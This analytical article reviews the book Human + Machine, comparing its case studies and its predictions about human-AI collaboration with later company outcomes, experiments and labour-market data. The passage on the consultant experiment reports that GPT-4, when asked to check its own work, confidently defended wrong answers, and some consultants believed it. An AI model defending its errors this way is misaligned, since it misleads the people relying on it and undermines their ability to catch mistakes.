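Stitch Fix had about 4.2 million active clients at its peak in 2021 and about 2.3 million in 2025. It went through several rounds of layoffs and closed its British business, although its revenue began to grow again in 2025. Customers can drop a clothing subscription for many reasons, and neither the fall in clients nor the recovery in revenue shows whether a stylist with an algorithm chooses better clothes than an algorithm alone. To test that, the company would have to send some customers boxes chosen only by the algorithm and compare how much they kept with how much other customers kept.

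Daugherty and Wilson praised the flexible schedules of Stitch Fix's stylists and wrote that internal surveys found most of them satisfied. In 2020 the company laid off about 1,400 stylists in California and planned to hire others in cheaper American cities. In 2021 it restricted the flexible hours, and many stylists quit. It also began letting customers buy clothes without a stylist. Stitch Fix still uses people and algorithms together, so the work has lasted. But in their account of the missing middle, Daugherty and Wilson largely overlook that a job a company needs can still be a bad one for workers to depend on.

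Amazon Go failed as a chain of shops and ended in 2026, when Amazon announced that it would close all of them along with its Fresh supermarkets. Daugherty and Wilson had expected stores of 10,000 to 40,000 square feet, but the first had about 1,800, and the chain never grew much beyond thirty shops. The checkout technology, which lets customers leave without stopping at a till, did better. Amazon now supplies it to hundreds of locations run by other companies, such as stadiums and airports.

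It is less clear whether they could do so without people watching. Daugherty and Wilson called the staff who checked the video a stopgap. The Information, a technology news site, reported in 2024 that people had still needed to review about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022. Amazon disputed this, saying its reviewers mainly labelled video to improve the system and checked only a small minority of purchases. If The Information's figure is right, Daugherty and Wilson were correct that such systems create work for trainers and sustainers, but wrong about how soon this system would need less of it. Many of the reviewers worked in India, so those jobs didn't go to the cashiers the technology was meant to replace.

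### General Electric's talking turbine

The chapter on fusion skills opens with a maintenance worker at a power plant talking to a turbine. The turbine's "digital twin", a software model based on sensor data from the real machine, warns that a rotor is wearing out four times faster than before and will lose 69 percent of its useful life. With 95 percent confidence, it recommends running the turbine differently, which it estimates will save $12 million by preventing a breakdown. After ten minutes the worker agrees. Daugherty and Wilson then write that General Electric's software, Predix, has transformed a standard maintenance job.

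Their source is a 14-minute video that General Electric's software division posted on YouTube in 2016. The scene is a product demonstration, and no customer is known to have saved the $12 million mentioned in it. Wilson nevertheless used General Electric as a leading example in both the Wharton and NCMM interviews.

General Electric had hoped to sell $15 billion of software a year by 2020, but it cut the business back in 2018, and Bill Ruh, who ran it, left at the end of that year. Much of the trouble came from the parent company's shortage of money and its attempt to compete with Amazon and Microsoft by building a general platform for all of industry. Neither had much to do with how technicians work with AI. GE Vernova, the energy company that split off from General Electric in 2024, still sells digital twin software that monitors equipment and predicts failures. Consulting a model of the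 machine is now an ordinary practice for technicians, but the book offers no evidence of how much it helps.

### The cases that lasted

Some of the book's examples have done better since it was published. Daugherty and Wilson wrote that the mining company Rio Tinto had met a major delay with its driverless ore trains in Australia, but the trains were running across its iron ore network by the end of 2018. The company still manages its remote equipment from a control centre in Perth. Zipline, whose drones had just begun to carry blood to Rwandan hospitals when the book was written, passed a million deliveries in 2024. Unlike most of the book's cases, it has also had an outside evaluation. A 2022 study in The Lancet Global Health found that drone deliveries were faster than road deliveries, and that after a year hospitals were throwing away 67 percent less expired blood.

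Amazon also still uses its warehouse robots, and had a million of them by the middle of 2025. That October, The New York Times reported on internal documents in which Amazon's robotics team hoped to eliminate the need for more than 600,000 hires by 2033. Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and did not represent its overall hiring plans.

These successes fit the book's argument only in part. A driverless train and a delivery drone still need people to supervise and load them, and Daugherty and Wilson insist that Rio Tinto is "hardly an example of pure automation". But in both cases the gain comes mainly from a machine doing a driver's whole job. According to the book's theory, such gains should be modest and eventually stall.

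### Robots in the car plants

BMW's first lightweight robot, which line workers named Miss Charlotte, arrived in 2013 and was still fitting insulation to car doors several years later. According to BMW Group's *Leipzig debut* (2026), a newer, humanoid robot called Figure 02 worked at the South Carolina plant for ten months, moving more than 90,000 metal parts for over 30,000 cars. BMW began testing another humanoid, AEON, in Leipzig in December 2025 and planned a full pilot for summer 2026. BMW says its aim is to "support people, not replace them".

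The work in South Carolina didn't look much like teamwork between people and robots. Figure 02 took sheet metal from a rack and placed it in a fixture, and an ordinary industrial robot welded it. BMW said the trial showed that the humanoid needed additional barriers and partitions, whereas the robots that Daugherty and Wilson admired worked without fences. Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) says the robot had to load the parts in 37 seconds, finish the whole task in 84, and place parts correctly 99 percent of the time. The target for human interventions was zero per shift, so any human help counted as a failure. Figure AI, which makes the robot, did not publish how well it did. The robot's 1,250 hours of running time amount to 125 ten-hour shifts, a serious trial but well short of ten months of continuous work.

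Mercedes-Benz is the harder case for the book. Daugherty and Wilson used it to show that car makers were bringing people back, and quoted its head of production planning, Markus Schaefer, on the reason: "The variety is too much to take on for the machines." That was true of robots that engineers had to program for each movement. On November 10, 2026, Google DeepMind's announcement "Gemini Robotics 2.5" reported that, in a proof of concept, a humanoid robot running the company's AI models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success. A robot that fails some of the time still needs a person nearby, but general-purpose robots are designed to handle the variety that Schaefer gave as the reason for needing people.

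## How was the book received, and what has later evidence shown?

### Reviews

Reviewers of *Human + Machine* mostly judged it as advice for managers and did not question its figures. Mark Peters, a retired US Air Force officer who reviewed the book for the *Air and Space Power Journal*, strongly recommended it to strategic leaders. He liked MELDS because it gives an organisation a way to set goals. His main objection was that the book isn't technical enough, so many of its proposals seem to amount to "buy the machine, train the algorithm, and watch the cash mount up". He wrote that an average programmer could build a generic machine-learning program in 15 minutes, but that fitting one to a company's real problem took expertise and very expensive processors. Processors are now less of an obstacle because companies can rent a capable model, but fitting one to the work is still hard.

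In *Don't Fear the Robots*, a review for the book-summary service getAbstract, Meyer (2022) found the book persuasive in arguing that success with AI doesn't require throwing millions of people out of work. He also called the book "fanciful" and thought some of its future jobs seemed unlikely, such as personnel specialists for robots, which the book calls machine relations managers. The duties look less fanciful now that companies use AI agents, but this doesn't show that Meyer was wrong to doubt the job, because a company can give the duties to a manager it already has.

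UXmatters, a magazine for people who design software interfaces, had doubts about the name "missing middle" but called the book the most valuable of more than half a dozen on AI that its reviewer had read. One reason was that it calmed fears that AI would replace designers. Daugherty and Wilson had written that interface designers would have "utmost importance", a claim the magazine's readers were likely to welcome.

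The management scholars Raisch and Krakowski (2021) made a more serious criticism, one that would apply even if every case in the book were accurate. Their article in the *Academy of Management Review*, *Artificial Intelligence and Management*, starts from three business books, including *Human + Machine*, that all advise companies to put augmentation first and associate it with better performance. Raisch and Krakowski argue that managers can't neatly separate augmentation from automation, because over time each affects the other. Aida, the bank assistant in *Human + Machine*, illustrates the problem, since each answer it learns from a human expert reduces the need for that expert later. Raisch and Krakowski expect overemphasising either one to harm companies and society, and advise companies to plan for both.

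### Influence

The book's three human roles reached a wider audience in 2023, when the World Economic Forum announced that opportunities would probably rise fastest for AI "trainers", "explainers" and "sustainers". It attributed this to *Jobs of Tomorrow* (2023), a white paper it had produced with Accenture. Nine of the thirteen people credited with producing the paper worked for Accenture, which also thanks Wilson in it for his guidance. The paper cites two other pieces by Daugherty and Wilson but not the book, and its section on emerging jobs uses different names for the roles. The Forum's use of the three terms therefore reflects Accenture's reach more than independent support for the idea.

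The meanings of the roles also changed. In the Forum's article, explainers design interfaces that make AI easy to use, whereas in the book they explain a system's decisions. The article also counts electrical engineers who design computer chips as trainers. Definitions this broad make it easier to find growth in all three roles, but much harder to tell whether the book predicted that growth.

Daugherty and Wilson published a sequel, *Radically Human*, in 2022. In *Mind Over Matter*, a review of the sequel, Tatu recalled their earlier argument that smart systems would not make large numbers of bank tellers and factory workers obsolete. A white paper that Accenture co-produced a year later estimated that language models could automate 60 percent of a bank teller's working time.

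Researchers also took up the book's ideas, usually under the name "collaborative intelligence", the title of Wilson and Daugherty's 2018 article. *Collaborative Intelligence* (2024), a scoping review, cites the book as a source for the concept and notes that nobody had tested the concept through systematic empirical research. The review searched 1,250 documents from 2012 to 2021 for working examples and found only 16 systems that qualified. Thirteen were prototypes, and only one, an adaptable robot workstation from the German company Festo, was on sale.

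The review set strict criteria. A system had to combine the strengths of people and AI toward a shared result, and the two had to respond to each other over a sustained period. The review excluded simple divisions of labour. It also excluded systems that people were teaching to work alone, and so left out much of what the book's trainers do. Some qualifying systems were impressive, at least on a small scale. One helped seven pathologists label cells in tissue samples, cutting their manual work by 91 percent and raising the quality of the data by about 4 percent. The search ended before ChatGPT was released, so the review provides little evidence of how common such systems are now.

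Daugherty and Wilson (2024), in *Human + Machine, Updated and Expanded*, added a chapter on generative AI and lengthened the book from 264 to 336 pages. In the new chapter, they explain foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind tools such as ChatGPT, and separate "no regrets" uses from larger strategic bets. Their argument hardly changed. They still promise six "entirely new" hybrid roles, and they defend the roles of trainer, explainer and sustainer in a passage headed "Why Three Roles Will Become More Important Than Ever". Bob Morris reviewed the new edition on his blog, calling it "brilliant" and raising no objections.

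### Do people and AI do better together?

The book's first central prediction is that people and AI working together will outperform either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested this by pooling 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results in different units, the researchers used Hedges' *g*:

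*g* = (average score of one group − average score of the other) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

They also applied a correction for small samples. By convention, a *g* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would beat about 74 percent of people without it. But the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). On the measures the experimenters chose, a company would on average have done better using only the stronger of the two.

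The average combines opposite results. When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination outperformed both, with a *g* of 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, with a *g* of −0.54. In one set of experiments, people identified birds with 81 percent accuracy and the AI with 73 percent, but together they reached 90 percent. At detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73 percent and people 55 percent, and the combination reached 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

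Most of these experiments arguably didn't test Daugherty and Wilson's idea, which is that companies should redesign work so that people and AI each do the parts they are best at. In more than 95 percent of the systems, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate subtasks to people and AI in advance. Their average result was positive but too uncertain to support a firm conclusion.

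In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and by late October had results from 420 papers. Much as in earlier research, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, because few experimenters had measured the AI alone. Teams in which people and AI handled different parts of the task did better than other teams, which supports the book's advice. But this comparison is exploratory, and it doesn't show that such teams beat the AI alone.

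Vaccaro and colleagues also found that AI helped people most when the AI alone was stronger than the person. This is awkward for Daugherty and Wilson, because employers have the most reason to replace the person on those tasks. If an employer still needs someone there for legal or safety reasons, the relevant comparison is between a person using AI and a person working alone. Otherwise, even a successful partnership may be temporary. *Collaborative Intelligence* describes a 2005 chess tournament in which two amateurs with a good method for using their computers beat grandmasters and powerful chess programs. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little.

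How people work with AI also matters. In *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026) report an experiment in which 244 consultants used GPT-4 to recommend a brand and write a memo to a chief executive. The researchers analysed nearly 5,000 of the consultants' exchanges with GPT-4. "Cyborgs" (60 percent) worked with the AI continuously on every part of the job. "Centaurs" (14 percent) used it for selected subtasks and kept control of the analysis. "Self-automators" (27 percent) handed over whole stretches of work and accepted the results with few or no changes.

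The cyborgs came closest to the book's skill of "holistic melding", but the centaurs chose the right brand most often. Some cyborgs asked the AI to check its own work and then believed its confident defence of a wrong answer. Cyborgs and centaurs both wrote more persuasive memos than the self-automators, who gained no skill in either the subject or using AI.

The consultants chose their own way of working, so the centaurs may have been better at the problem to begin with. There were also only about 34 centaurs. Everyone had GPT-4, so the experiment can't show whether people working with AI did better than people or AI alone. More than a quarter of the consultants, who were highly trained and knew that someone would evaluate their work, let GPT-4 do most of it.

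The best evidence for augmentation comes from a workplace study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond of more than 5,000 customer support agents. The agents' company introduced an assistant that suggested replies during chats, much like the chatbot for bank staff that Daugherty described in 2018. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15 percent more problems per hour. The least experienced gained about twice that, while the most experienced gained little and the quality of their work fell slightly. The World Economic Forum white paper also cites the study as evidence of lower staff turnover. A 15 percent gain across a large workforce is valuable, but it is far below Wilson's "two to more than six times".

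### Has AI mostly augmented jobs?

Daugherty and Wilson's second prediction was that AI would mainly change jobs rather than eliminate them. Economy-wide figures are consistent with this so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no discernible link between AI and overall employment. In US payroll records, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 4 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with about 6 percent across all occupations.

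Those records come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which followed between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. Young workers did much worse than the totals suggest. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the less exposed ones. Their employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the less exposed ones (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15 percent. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers, and most of the change came from firms hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals.

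Brynjolfsson and colleagues also separated occupations by how people use AI in them, based on conversations with Anthropic's model Claude. Young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where users had the AI do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where AI mostly complemented the worker, especially for experienced people. This is probably the best labour-market support for the book's distinction between automation and augmentation, but it also means that a good deal of automation is happening and that it is hurting beginners.

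The result seems to conflict with the customer support study, in which beginners gained the most. One explanation is that employers may need fewer beginners when each one gets more done. Another is that AI is best at knowledge people can write down, the kind new graduates mostly have, and weaker at what people learn through practice. Daugherty and Wilson correctly expected AI to help people with little training do skilled work, but they gave much less thought to whether employers would keep hiring such people.

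AI may not be the main cause. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT (*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, 2026). However, the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when the researchers leave out technology firms. A study by Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum, which *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) summarises, found that companies adopting AI cut early-career hiring by 22 percent from 2023. But companies that adopt AI may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring.

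A broader count supports this. In *1m+ missing jobs*, Irwin and Brown (2026), of the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, report that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs (about 4.5 percent) than it would have if growth had continued on its 2005 to 2019 path. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say that employers never hired the missing workers.

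The 1.5 million figure measures the distance from a trend line, and nobody knows whether that trend would have continued without AI. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. RAISE US also has a stake in the subject. Boak (2026) describes it in *AI is plowing through the workplace* as a nonprofit with more than $500 million for education and training, whose partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic.

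Freelance work shows earlier what AI can replace, because clients can switch to AI without dismissing anyone. Within four months of ChatGPT's release, writers' monthly earnings on one platform had fallen by 5.2 percent, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Another study it describes found that demand for freelance machine-learning programming rose by 24 percent, so AI also created work, though for different people.

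AI agents can now do much more freelance work than they could in October 2025. That month, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index to measure how often an agent completes a real, paid freelance project at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3 percent.

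The index doesn't measure employment, and a client still needs someone who can recognise the 59 percent of projects on which the agent falls short. That favours experienced people over beginners, as in the payroll data. But the agents in this test work without a human partner. Daugherty and Wilson wrote for companies whose AI could handle parts of a job. An agent that can finish two projects in five gives managers the option of assigning it a whole project, which their book barely considers.

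### Accenture's own staff

Accenture has followed some of the book's advice. In September 2025 it said it had trained more than 550,000 employees in the basics of generative AI. It also said it was quickly letting go of people when it did not consider retraining them viable. Its workforce had shrunk by about 12,000 in three months, to 779,000, and it expected to spend $865 million on restructuring.

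A year later, Fairfield (2026) reported in *Accenture CEO* that the company's annual revenue had risen by $4.5 billion to $74.2 billion and that revenue per employee had increased. The chief executive, Julie Sweet, credited AI with the productivity gains. Accenture plans to add staff in 2027, including at entry level, but more slowly, because AI lets it take on more work without increasing staff as fast as revenue. The white paper it produced with the World Economic Forum had given some warning of this by ranking management analysts, the American job category that includes management consultants, second among the occupations most open to automation, with 70 percent of their working time exposed.
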